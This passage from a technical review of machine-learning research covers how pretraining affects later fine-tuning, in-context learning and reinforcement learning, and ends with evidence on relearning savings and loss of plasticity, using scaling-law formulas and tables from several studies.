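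Hernandez and colleagues also replaced half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages. This raised k to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096. By the formula, the mixture saves 11 times as much data as text alone at the first character of Python, but only about 4 times as much after 300,000 characters. More closely related pretraining data therefore made the benefit larger and more like a pure head start.

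Some of the saving could have come from Python hidden in the pretraining text. Before fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on Python data equal in size to 0.3% of that text. If the text contained that much Python, adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective Python data. Instead, it grew by a factor of 4.5, which suggests that hidden Python accounts for less than a third of the effect.

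In this experiment, a model ten times larger saved about 2.4 times as much data. Results from other fields differ on whether larger models benefit more from pretraining. With particle-physics data, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found that pretraining lowered the loss at every model size and helped larger models more. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fitted a similar power law to six tasks using recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Pretraining saved data on all six, but the exponent for model size was always negative, so smaller models had larger relative savings.

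### When new data is plentiful

The formula applies only when Python is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python a model would need to get within 1% of the loss it could reach with unlimited data, and fitted the formula only to datasets less than a tenth of that size. With more data, the saving shrank, and for small models it became negative. For example, models with 1 million weights did better when trained from scratch if they had more than 100 million characters of Python.

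More fine-tuning didn't fix this. The small pretrained models still fell short with 10 or even 100 times the data they should have needed. Hernandez and his co-authors call this loss of plasticity "ossification", meaning that pretraining leaves the weights hard to change. They did little to optimize the fine-tuning settings, though, so better settings might have removed the problem. They also say large models might behave differently.

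*ATLAS* (2025), which measured transfer between 38 languages, includes a formula to help developers building a model for a new language decide whether to start from a multilingual model or train from scratch.

### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues didn't vary the amount of pretraining, so their formula can't predict what more of it would save. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied both stages. He took 15 checkpoints of a language model with 2.8 billion weights and fine-tuned each on ten different amounts of data from each of five datasets. He then fitted this formula:

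loss = (A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the number of fine-tuning tokens. E is the loss that no amount of either can remove. As pretraining continues, A·p^−α shrinks towards zero and leaves G, the transfer gap. Only fine-tuning data can reduce that part of the loss. If G were zero, enough pretraining would make fine-tuning unnecessary.

The last two columns below show how much of the loss above E each option would remove, starting from the final checkpoint at 143,000 steps. They are calculated from Barnett's fitted values.

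| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap (G) | Unlimited further pretraining | Ten times more fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional biographies | 2.570 | 2% | 25% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 7% | 25% |
| Company emails | 0.595 | 18% | 31% |
| Cat genome | 0.548 | 2% | 41% |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 20% | 13% |

The biographies describe people in an invented world, so it makes sense that more real text would hardly help. The mathematics papers are the only case where unlimited pretraining would help more than increasing the fine-tuning data tenfold.

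The cat genome has a surprisingly small gap for data so unlike ordinary text. Barnett explains this by the genome's high E of 2.677, which suggests that the sequence contains little the model can learn. Random digits would have a small gap for the same reason. A small gap can therefore mean either that pretraining transfers well or that the data contains little to learn.

All these results come from one model and 10 to 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning data, at most a page or two of text. The estimates for unlimited pretraining also extrapolate far beyond the experiments. For the mathematics papers, the 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.17, so there may be no gap.

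### Why the choice of formula matters

In Barnett's formula, pretraining doesn't affect β, so it cuts the fine-tuning data needed by the same factor at every loss. For the biographies, the final checkpoint needs about 1/70 as much fine-tuning data as the checkpoint after 1,000 steps to reach the same loss. The rate gain is therefore constant, whereas in Hernandez's formula it fades.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, added the effects together instead:

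error = E + (pretraining data)^−α/λ₁ + (model size)^−β/λ₂ + (fine-tuning data)^−γ/λ₃

With this formula, more pretraining lowers the error by the same number of points however much fine-tuning data there is, which is a pure head start. They tested image classifiers with 2.5 to 38 million weights, pretrained on between 5% and 100% of about 1.2 million photographs. The fitted exponents for the error rate on four image collections were:

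| Image collection | Pretraining data (α) | Model size (β) | Fine-tuning data (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 0.620 | 4.882 | 0.377 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.412 | 5.086 | 0.359 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.609 | 1.797 | 0.587 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.129 | 4.975 | 0.331 |

Yang, Wei and colleagues conclude that pretraining data matters most, followed by model size and then fine-tuning data. The exponents alone don't establish this ranking, because the size of each effect also depends on its λ. When they fitted loss instead of error, fine-tuning data had a slightly larger exponent than pretraining data on two of the four collections. The pretraining-data exponent for CIFAR-10 is also hard to believe, because it would mean that doubling the pretraining data removes 99.9% of the error due to limited pretraining.

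These three formulas describe a fading rate gain, a constant rate gain and a head start, and part of that difference comes from the form each team chose. Barnett compared alternatives by how well they predicted held-out runs, but all five he lists multiply the pretraining and fine-tuning terms. A direct test would fit both additive and multiplicative formulas to the same runs, over a much wider range of fine-tuning data.

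Theory suggests that the savings also depend on how the amount of pretraining data grows alongside the amount of new data. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) analyzed a simple linear model. Depending on that growth, using both datasets can make the model's error fall as a steeper power of the amount of new data than using either alone.

### Relearning a forgotten language

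Earlier training can still help a network with a task it no longer seems able to do. Hermann Ebbinghaus described the same effect in people in 1885. They relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, and psychologists call the difference savings.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested speech-recognition models for savings, by analogy with children adopted into another country. In one experiment, they trained models on German for 8,400 steps, then switched them entirely to French. After 4,000 steps of French, the models predicted German tokens with 25.9% accuracy, compared with 25.4% when the input was scrambled, so they had almost stopped using the German audio.

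When the models were later trained on German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than control models that had started with English instead of German. Most of the saving therefore came from the earlier training on German, not from having learned a second language.

To find where the saving came from, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the former German learners and the French-only models, then briefly retrained the joins between swapped and original layers in French before starting German. Swapping the first four of the 12 layers that process the audio reduced the advantage most. These layers respond to basic properties of sound that both languages share, so learning French required fewer changes to them.

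A single threshold can't show whether a network started ahead or learned faster, and the 14.3% excludes the 8,400 earlier steps. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compared associations that a network had learned before with others it had seen equally often but never learned. The network relearned the first group faster than it learned the second, but the gap was largest early on and approached zero as both groups neared their maximum.

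A test of compounding needs a long series of tasks, which neither experiment has. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) comes closer. It introduced ten visual tasks one at a time and retrained the network on the old ones with each addition. The second task took longer to learn than the first, so an experiment with only two tasks would have found only harm, but earlier learning helped more and more from the third task to the tenth.

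The effort needed to relearn an old task also fell roughly as a power of the number of times the network had trained on it. If the nth round takes effort proportional to n^−a, the network completes rounds at a speed proportional to n^a. If we measure progress in completed rounds, this is the growth equation with φ = a. This result is some of the clearest evidence of compounding in a network, but it covers only ten visual tasks and the pattern may not continue beyond them.

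### Learning from examples in the prompt

Pretraining also gives language models a second way to learn, called in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. For example, given a few words in an invented code and their translations, it may be able to translate the next word.

Induction heads are a simple form of this. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict it. Most models need at least two layers of attention heads to do this. The first marks each token with the one before it, and the second uses those marks to find the token that followed the earlier A.

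*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, including in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence from training. At first, the models gained nothing from an earlier occurrence of a pattern. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, induction heads formed, in-context learning improved sharply, and the training loss showed a small bump.

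The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement, and disabling one in a trained model shows only that the model uses it now. Changing the architecture to make induction easier gives more convincing evidence. With that change, one-layer models developed in-context learning that they otherwise never acquire, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier.

Induction heads are probably only part of the explanation. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes them from the heads that produce function vectors, the internal task summaries described earlier. The two kinds are correlated but work differently, and the function-vector heads may matter more when a model learns a task from a few solved examples.

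Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when induction heads form:

training steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of text passages in each step and C is the length of each passage in tokens. The formula held for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, so larger models didn't form these heads sooner. With passages of 1,024 tokens, it predicts about 2,800 steps at 16 passages per step and 780 steps at 512 passages per step. The larger batches make learning faster when measured in steps but slower when measured in tokens, because they use about 410 million tokens instead of 46 million.

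Forming induction heads earlier did not always help later training. As Aoyama and colleagues increased the batch size, the heads formed earlier and the final loss fell, but beyond 64 passages per batch the loss rose again. They suspect this happened because larger batches leave fewer updates for the same amount of text. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of forming induction heads early, but it provides no evidence that doing so speeds up learning in a lasting way.

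### How in-context learning changes during pretraining

Copying is only the simplest way to use a prompt. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which copying gives the wrong answer. The prompt defines the word endings "-or" (big), "-il" (small), "-um" (one) and "-nak" (many). It also gives "zud-or-um" as the word for one big "zud". The model must then produce the word for many big "wugs". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example answers "wug-or-um".

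Researchers followed OLMo-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, through pretraining. They blocked its access to different parts of the prompt to find out what its answers depended on.

| Change | Tokens of pretraining |
|---|---|
| The word "many" affects the answer more than the closest example does | 336 to 630 billion |
| The model picks the right answer from four more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
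| It writes the right answer without being given choices | about 3.6 trillion |

The model could recall each ending and produce the combinations shown in the prompt long before it could do the task. Learning to combine these parts took more than a trillion further tokens, whereas combining known parts took relatively little time in Lee and colleagues' model of shaping. Only four of 16 series of checkpoints ended clearly above chance.

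Targeted practice was much faster. Yang, Guo and colleagues continued pretraining a model with 1.7 billion weights, replacing 3% of its text with artificial documents that defined endings and then used them. After 50 million tokens, the model had almost stopped copying and wrote the right answer 56% of the time, up from almost never. Progress in ordinary pretraining may therefore be slow more because this skill rarely helps predict the text than because it is hard to learn.

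In-context learning can develop gradually, and in small artificial settings it can later fade. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) found gradual, predictable improvement on complex tasks and apparent jumps on easier pattern tasks, possibly because the checkpoints were too far apart to show the steps between. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes networks that first learn a general method for using the prompt and later replace it with memorized answers.

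In-context learning speeds up learning on a new task, because an untrained network learns nothing from examples in a prompt. Hernandez and colleagues speculatively estimated the size of this gain by treating the prompt as fine-tuning data. For a model as large as GPT-3, they estimated that 300 characters of Python would multiply the effective data by 2.8. To get this figure, they extrapolated their formula to models about 100 times larger and datasets about 100,000 times smaller than those they had tested.

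What a model learns from a prompt can't compound by itself, because it disappears with the prompt unless later training stores it in the weights. Getting better at one use of a prompt may not help with others. Yang, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-weight model on exercises that defined a term and then asked a question about it. Its accuracy rose by 17 points or more on two of three sorting tasks with made-up category names, but it got no better at the word endings.

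## Does more pretraining make reinforcement learning faster?

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the data contain the right answer, so a model can learn from text it would never have written itself. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns only from its own attempts and their rewards, so a good answer can become more common only if the model already produces it sometimes. The speed of RL therefore depends on what the model could do beforehand, much of which comes from pretraining.

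### Learning from occasional successes

Researchers often describe a model's starting point by its pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a pass@64 of about 47%.

A common RL method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. When all the attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The table shows how often a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures.

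| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% makes useful groups almost ten times as common, while raising it from 10% to 50% makes them less than twice as common. Above 50%, they become rarer again. These counts are only a rough guide to learning speed, because groups also differ in how much they change the model, but they suggest that better pretraining should speed up RL a lot on problems the model almost never solves and much less on problems it already solves fairly often.

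### Training chess models from scratch

In the chess experiments that supplied the slope measure described earlier, Shen and colleagues ran every stage of training themselves, so they could vary the pretraining and see how RL changed. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games from the chess website Lichess. Each move took four tokens: the piece, the square it left, the square it reached, and a marker for special events such as check.

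They then fine-tuned the models to write a reasoning trace before each answer. Each trace consists only of possible continuations of the game, proposed by a pretrained model, with no words. The fine-tuned models learned to list several continuations and then choose the best one.

The last stage was RL on puzzles, each with only one correct sequence of moves. A model received a reward of 1 for getting the whole sequence right and 0 otherwise. RL took a lot of compute (about 160 GPU-hours for 2,000 steps with a 50-million-weight model), so Shen and colleagues ran it on only 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length. These covered four of the ten sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights.

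### One formula for both stages

Shen and colleagues summarized the 36 runs in a joint scaling law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the model's pass@1 on the puzzles after an amount C of RL compute. L is its loss at the end of pretraining, N is its number of weights, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, which they set at 10²⁰ operations, the top of their range. When C equals C_ref, the bracket is zero and R equals f(L). The function g is how much R changes with each tenfold increase in RL compute.

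Models with lower pretraining loss, meaning they were better at predicting human moves, reached a higher level, f, after RL. The rank correlation between loss and f was 0.99 in absolute value. But a score after 10²⁰ operations reflects any difference in learning speed during RL as well as the head start from pretraining. To separate the two, the table also uses a curve that Shen and colleagues fitted to the scores before RL. The three losses in the table are examples, and the other numbers are calculated from the fitted curves.

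| Pretraining loss | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after 10²⁰ operations of RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

The model with the lowest loss starts RL 11 points ahead of the one with the highest and finishes 29 points ahead. If lower loss gave only a head start, the gap would have stayed at 11 points. The exact gains are uncertain because the curve for scores before RL fits less closely than the curve for scores after RL, but the gap widens considerably.

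The fitted slopes also suggest that more pretraining speeds up reinforcement learning. They rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84). Larger models also improved slightly faster, but a tenfold increase in size raised the slope only about half as much as a tenfold increase in tokens. Within the tested range, there was no general sign that longer pretraining caused the loss of plasticity seen in small models in the Python experiments.

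Shen and colleagues checked the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others. The typical error was about 2 percentage points. When they left out every run with 680 million weights, the error for those runs was nearly 5 points, so predictions for still larger models would be less reliable. The slope was also harder to predict than the level.

### What the logarithm means

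When the slope (the points gained per tenfold increase in RL compute) rises linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same amount to it. In Shen and colleagues' fits, that amount was between 1.6 and 1.9 points, depending on which model size they left out. If it is 1.7, and a model pretrained on half a billion tokens has a slope of 5 points (an invented figure), the same model pretrained on 5 billion tokens would have a slope of 6.7.

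| Pretraining tokens | Points gained per tenfold of RL compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5.0 | |
| 5 billion | 6.7 | 34% |
| 50 billion | 8.4 | 25% |

The next 1.7 points would take 450 billion more tokens. Doubling the original slope would take about 870 times as much pretraining, and doubling it again would take about 760,000 times as much as that. These last two figures are far outside the range of the experiments, but they illustrate how weak a logarithmic effect becomes. Each further 1.7-point increase in speed takes ten times as much training as the one before, whereas under compounding each would take less.

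Within an RL run, each time the total compute used doubles, the points gained per further operation halve. Doubling the pretraining tokens adds only about half a point to the slope, which makes RL about 10% faster in this example. Longer pretraining therefore speeds up every part of the RL run, but far too little to cancel the slowdown within the run.

### The same pattern in mathematics

Shen and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary text. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages, and took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each checkpoint the same supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and up to 3,000 steps of RL on about 25,000 problems.

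The results followed the same pattern as in chess. Checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss reached higher scores after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

Shen and colleagues call this a qualitative case study, and it is much weaker evidence than the chess runs. All 14 checkpoints come from a single pretraining run of one model, so a peculiarity of that run would affect them all. They also cover only a 20-fold range of tokens, over which a straight line and a gentle curve can look much the same. Since most of the text was mathematical, we can't tell from this experiment whether more pretraining on general text would have had the same effect.

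### A faster learner or a higher ceiling?

Scores are capped at 100%, so they cannot keep rising linearly with the logarithm of compute. Shen and colleagues expect the full curve to be S-shaped, with slow progress at first, a steep middle and a plateau. Most of their runs were too short to reach the plateau, so they fitted a straight line to the part they could see. They warn that the link between pretraining and slope may not hold outside the range they measured.

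A model's place on the S-curve affects its fitted slope, as with the shrunken slopes on the easy puzzles mentioned earlier. If one model has reached the steep middle while another is still near the start, the first will have a steeper fitted line even if both curves have the same shape.

The height of the plateau also affects the slope. On an S-curve of this kind, the slope at the midpoint is proportional to the distance between the starting score and the plateau. Suppose two models start at 5% and reach their midpoints after the same amount of RL, but one levels off at 25% and the other at 45%. At the midpoint, the first will have gained 10 points and the second 20, and the second will have twice the slope, even though each has covered half the distance to its plateau in the same time.

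Better pretraining seems to raise the plateau. Shen and colleagues could estimate the plateau only for their models with 20 million weights, whose RL runs lasted long enough to start levelling off. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% across ten runs and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. Some of the apparent increase in learning speed may therefore come from the higher plateau, which leaves more room to improve.

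For a developer with a fixed amount of RL compute, this makes little difference, since the better-pretrained model gains more points either way. It matters more for compounding, because a higher plateau lets the model improve further before it stops but doesn't mean it reaches that plateau sooner.

### Is longer pretraining worth its cost?

The comparisons so far don't count the compute used for pretraining. Shen and colleagues also fixed the total compute and asked how best to divide it between pretraining and RL. This is a stricter test of strong transfer, because more pretraining leaves less compute for RL.

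With small budgets, putting almost everything into pretraining worked best. Starting RL earlier gave the model more RL steps, but these didn't make up for its weaker start. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and less, and the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for models with 20 million weights.

When Shen and colleagues used the joint law to choose the model size as well, the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% to 28% as the optimal size increased from 50 million to 680 million weights. Pretraining still took most of the compute at every budget they considered, but its share fell. If the rate gain from pretraining were compounding, we might expect that share to grow.

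The answer also depended on whether performance was measured by pass@1 or pass@16. RL raised pass@1 throughout, but for the larger models it left pass@16 almost flat and sometimes lowered it slightly. More pretraining was often the better way to raise pass@16.

### More data or a larger model?

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in pretraining RL can work. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and applied RL to checkpoints along the way, without supervised fine-tuning first.

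After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. Some of this gain may reflect better formatting rather than better mathematics, because the early checkpoints couldn't reliably follow the question-and-answer format and the RL reward included points for formatting. Success at this stage also depended on chance. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some RL runs didn't improve at all, and the 18% figure comes from runs that did.

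On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, RL on the same checkpoints was less effective. One of two remedies Bansal and colleagues tried was to pretrain a model four times as large on the same text. It scored higher both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the smaller model did.

The other remedy kept the smaller model but added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning, which made the gains from RL substantially larger. The added text increased total tokens by only a fifth, which would barely change the slope in the chess formula, so its content probably mattered much more than its amount. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on text closely related to the target task likewise increased the effective data transferred.

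However, Bansal and colleagues trained every RL run until it stopped improving, so their gains measure how much RL can improve a model (the plateau of the S-curve), not how quickly it does so. A larger model could gain the same number of points in fewer steps, and this comparison would not show it.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did measure speed. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights on mathematics problems, and fitted the share of wrong answers, E, with a power law in RL compute:

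E ∝ C^(−k), where k = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

N is again the number of weights. A larger k means that errors fall faster. As N grows, k rises but never exceeds K_max, and it reaches half of K_max when N equals N₀. One fit for the base models gave K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion weights. The table shows what these values imply.

| Model size (billions of weights) | k | Errors removed by ten times more RL compute |
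|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 1% |
| 7 | 0.047 | 10% |
| 14 | 0.070 | 15% |
| 32 | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 | 0.114 | 23% |
| No limit | 0.135 | 27% |

Going from 7 billion to 14 billion weights removes an extra 5% of errors for each tenfold increase in compute. Increasing the size beyond 72 billion weights would remove at most another 4%, but this limit is an extrapolation because the largest model tested had 72 billion weights. The same form of equation fitted a second family of models, Llama 3, with somewhat different constants.

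Large models have an advantage partly because progress is measured by the share of errors removed instead of points gained. A gain of 5 points removes about 5% of the errors of a model that starts at 5% correct, but 10% of the errors of one that starts at 50%, so small models seem to learn especially slowly. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues also fit an S-curve to the same runs and suggest that k approximates the curve's steepest slope.

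Each training step also takes more compute in a larger model. Early in RL, the model with 32 billion weights was ahead of the one with 72 billion at equal compute, because it had completed more steps. These comparisons vary model size, not the length of pretraining, so they can't confirm the link between tokens and slope in the chess runs. They do show that a better starting model can speed up RL, and that each further improvement adds less speed.

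### Knowing the parts is not always enough

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that overall accuracy is a poor guide to what RL will achieve. She proposes measuring, before RL, whether the model can perform each skill a problem requires and whether it ever produces a complete solution. A model could have all the skills and still never combine them into a complete solution, in which case RL would have nothing to reward.

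To test this, Qu trained small language models on two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. The test problems combined two to four operations, and RL rewarded only solutions that were correct throughout. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3-1.7B, after different kinds of supervised training. Every version had 150 RL updates.

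| Supervised training | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Gain in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% | 3.3% | 17.2% | 16.9 |
| F and G separately, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 38.8 |
| F and G separately, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 23.7 |

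The version in the second row performed each operation perfectly on its own but did not improve with RL. A hundred examples of combined operations were enough for RL to improve it. Every row used the same amount of RL, so the last column also shows how average learning speeds compare. The speed is zero when the model never succeeds, highest when it succeeds occasionally, and lower when it has little left to learn, roughly as expected from the table of mixed groups.

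Gemma-3-1B, one of the three models, seemed to be an exception. After training on F and G separately, it also solved none of the test problems before RL, but RL then raised its pass@1 to 48%. Qu found in the training logs that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems in the RL training set at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were evidently enough for RL to begin improving it. A model can therefore be ready to learn from RL even if it solves none of the test problems beforehand.

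Qu's other measure, mastery of the separate skills, was less informative. The version in the third row still scored 0% when asked to perform G alone, although it used G correctly inside some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges her results don't show that testing the separate skills improves on predictions made by counting complete solutions. Her tasks are also far simpler than real mathematics, where a solution rarely breaks down into two known operations.

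Bansal and colleagues found a similar link on real problems, where checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

### Does RL sharpen old skills or compose new ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new. Some think it only makes the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce occasionally. Qu describes work by Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained with RL did better on a single attempt, but that their base models often caught up when allowed enough attempts. Others think RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has into new ones. Qu also cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which models that had learned two functions separately learned through RL to combine them, which their earlier training had not covered.

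The order of training stages may explain some of the disagreement. When Bansal and colleagues applied RL after supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly, as expected from sharpening. When they applied RL directly to the same pretraining checkpoint, both metrics rose. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the same questions, so RL mostly refined what that model knew, while the model without fine-tuning had to find its own solutions.

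The effect of RL also depends on how hard the problem is. Shen and colleagues tracked how likely their models were to play each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often brought a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move the model already preferred. The increased preference for wrong moves may help explain why pass@16 barely rose.

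If RL only sharpens, it can progress quickly while the model has occasional successes to build on, but progress stops once those answers are reliable. The model would then need more pretraining to produce new ones. If RL also composes, it can make a once-rare combination reliable enough to use as part of a harder task. One round of RL would then prepare the model for the next, and learning could in principle compound.

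Shen, Bansal, Tan, Qu and their co-workers measured the effect of only a single round, so their results can't show whether this happens. Tan and colleagues also checked whether the benefits of RL on mathematics spread to other tasks. Their models improved on other mathematics tests but hardly at all on programming and science questions, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

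## When does earlier training slow later learning?

A network trained on something new may lose what it learned before, which researchers call forgetting, or it may learn the new material more slowly than it once would have, which they call loss of plasticity. If a model learns French and then German, forgetting would make its French worse, while loss of plasticity would make its German improve more slowly than if it had trained less on French.

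Forgetting and loss of plasticity can occur separately. Plantinga and colleagues' speech models had almost stopped using German audio by the end of their French training, yet they relearned German faster than models that had never learned it. Loss of plasticity threatens compounding more directly, because learning speed falls as the network learns more.

### Bad starts and warm starts

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image classifier on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, then on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network's final accuracy was lower than that of a network trained only on sharp photographs. In the worst cases it made about three times as many errors.

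This early window is called a critical period, by analogy with kittens, whose sight can suffer permanently if they can't use one eye early in life. Blurring the images for 40 passes through the training data did the most harm at around pass 30, when the network was learning fastest, and little or none later on.

Early training on upside-down photographs or scrambled labels had no lasting effect, and even replacing the photographs with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Noise gives the network no information about photographs, but blurred images train it to treat photographs as having no fine detail. This fits the hierarchical account of learning, because blurring removes the small-scale features that later layers build on and turning a photograph upside down does not. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports the same kind of critical period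 in networks that use only linear functions.

Earlier training on good data can also reduce a network's final accuracy. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a network on half of the CIFAR-10 training photographs and then on all of them. It classified 74.4% of new photographs correctly, compared with 78.0% for a network trained from random weights on the full set from the start. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%.

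Both networks fitted their training photographs equally well. Earlier training helped the warm-started network reach that fit sooner, but lowered its final score on new data. Some training settings closed the gap in scores, but they also removed the time saving. The final weights of networks trained with those settings had little in common with their starting weights, which suggests that the networks had discarded most of what they learned in the first stage.

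### Thousands of tasks in a row

Plasticity can also decline slowly over many tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

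The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little or no better than a linear network. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023) reports a similar experiment in which accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

The scores often rose before they fell. In another test, Dohare and colleagues added the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and compared the network with one retrained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped until there were about 40 classes, then began to hurt, and by 100 classes the network's accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained network's. The ten visual tasks that gave some of the clearest evidence of compounding may therefore have been too few to reveal a later decline.

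Reinforcement learning can fail even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. Its performance rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing every episode. In reinforcement learning, the learner's behaviour determines its data, so the data can keep changing during a fixed task.

### Learning Vietnamese after eight other languages

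Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, at the AI company Zyphra, looked for the same decline in language models. Their eight models had 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. The models trained on 5 billion tokens of each language in turn, then repeated the 40-billion-token cycle. After each cycle, the researchers ran the Vietnamese test by training a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens.

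At first, training on the other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, reducing the area under the loss curve by about 0.5% in the model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5% in the one with 314 million. Every model later got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to get worse right after the first cycle, while the model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh.

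Further training starts to hurt at the reversal, but the model may not be worse off overall until much later. The model with 27 million weights began to decline after about 80 billion tokens, but its Vietnamese learning took 320 billion to fall back to its level after the first cycle. Part of the decline could reflect a worse starting point rather than slower learning.

The decline can also happen without sudden changes of language. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, the models still got worse at learning Vietnamese, but the decline was slower. The model with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens to fall back to its first result.

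### When does the decline begin?

For each model, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated the onset, the number of blocks after which its Vietnamese learning started to get worse. Some languages prepared the models for Vietnamese better than others, so they used only tests that came straight after Chinese, German or Russian, and smoothed the results. Of the four formulas they tried, a power law fitted best:

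T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

T is the onset, measured in blocks of 5 billion tokens, and P is the number of weights. For a model with 1 billion weights, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion weights, T is about 1,800 blocks, or 9 trillion tokens. The last three columns of the table below come from the formula.

| Weights | Measured onset (blocks) | Predicted onset (blocks) | Tokens | Tokens per weight |
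|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 | 22 billion | 4,500 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 | 47 billion | 3,900 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 | 160 billion | 3,000 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 | 280 billion | 2,700 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 | 690 billion | 2,200 |
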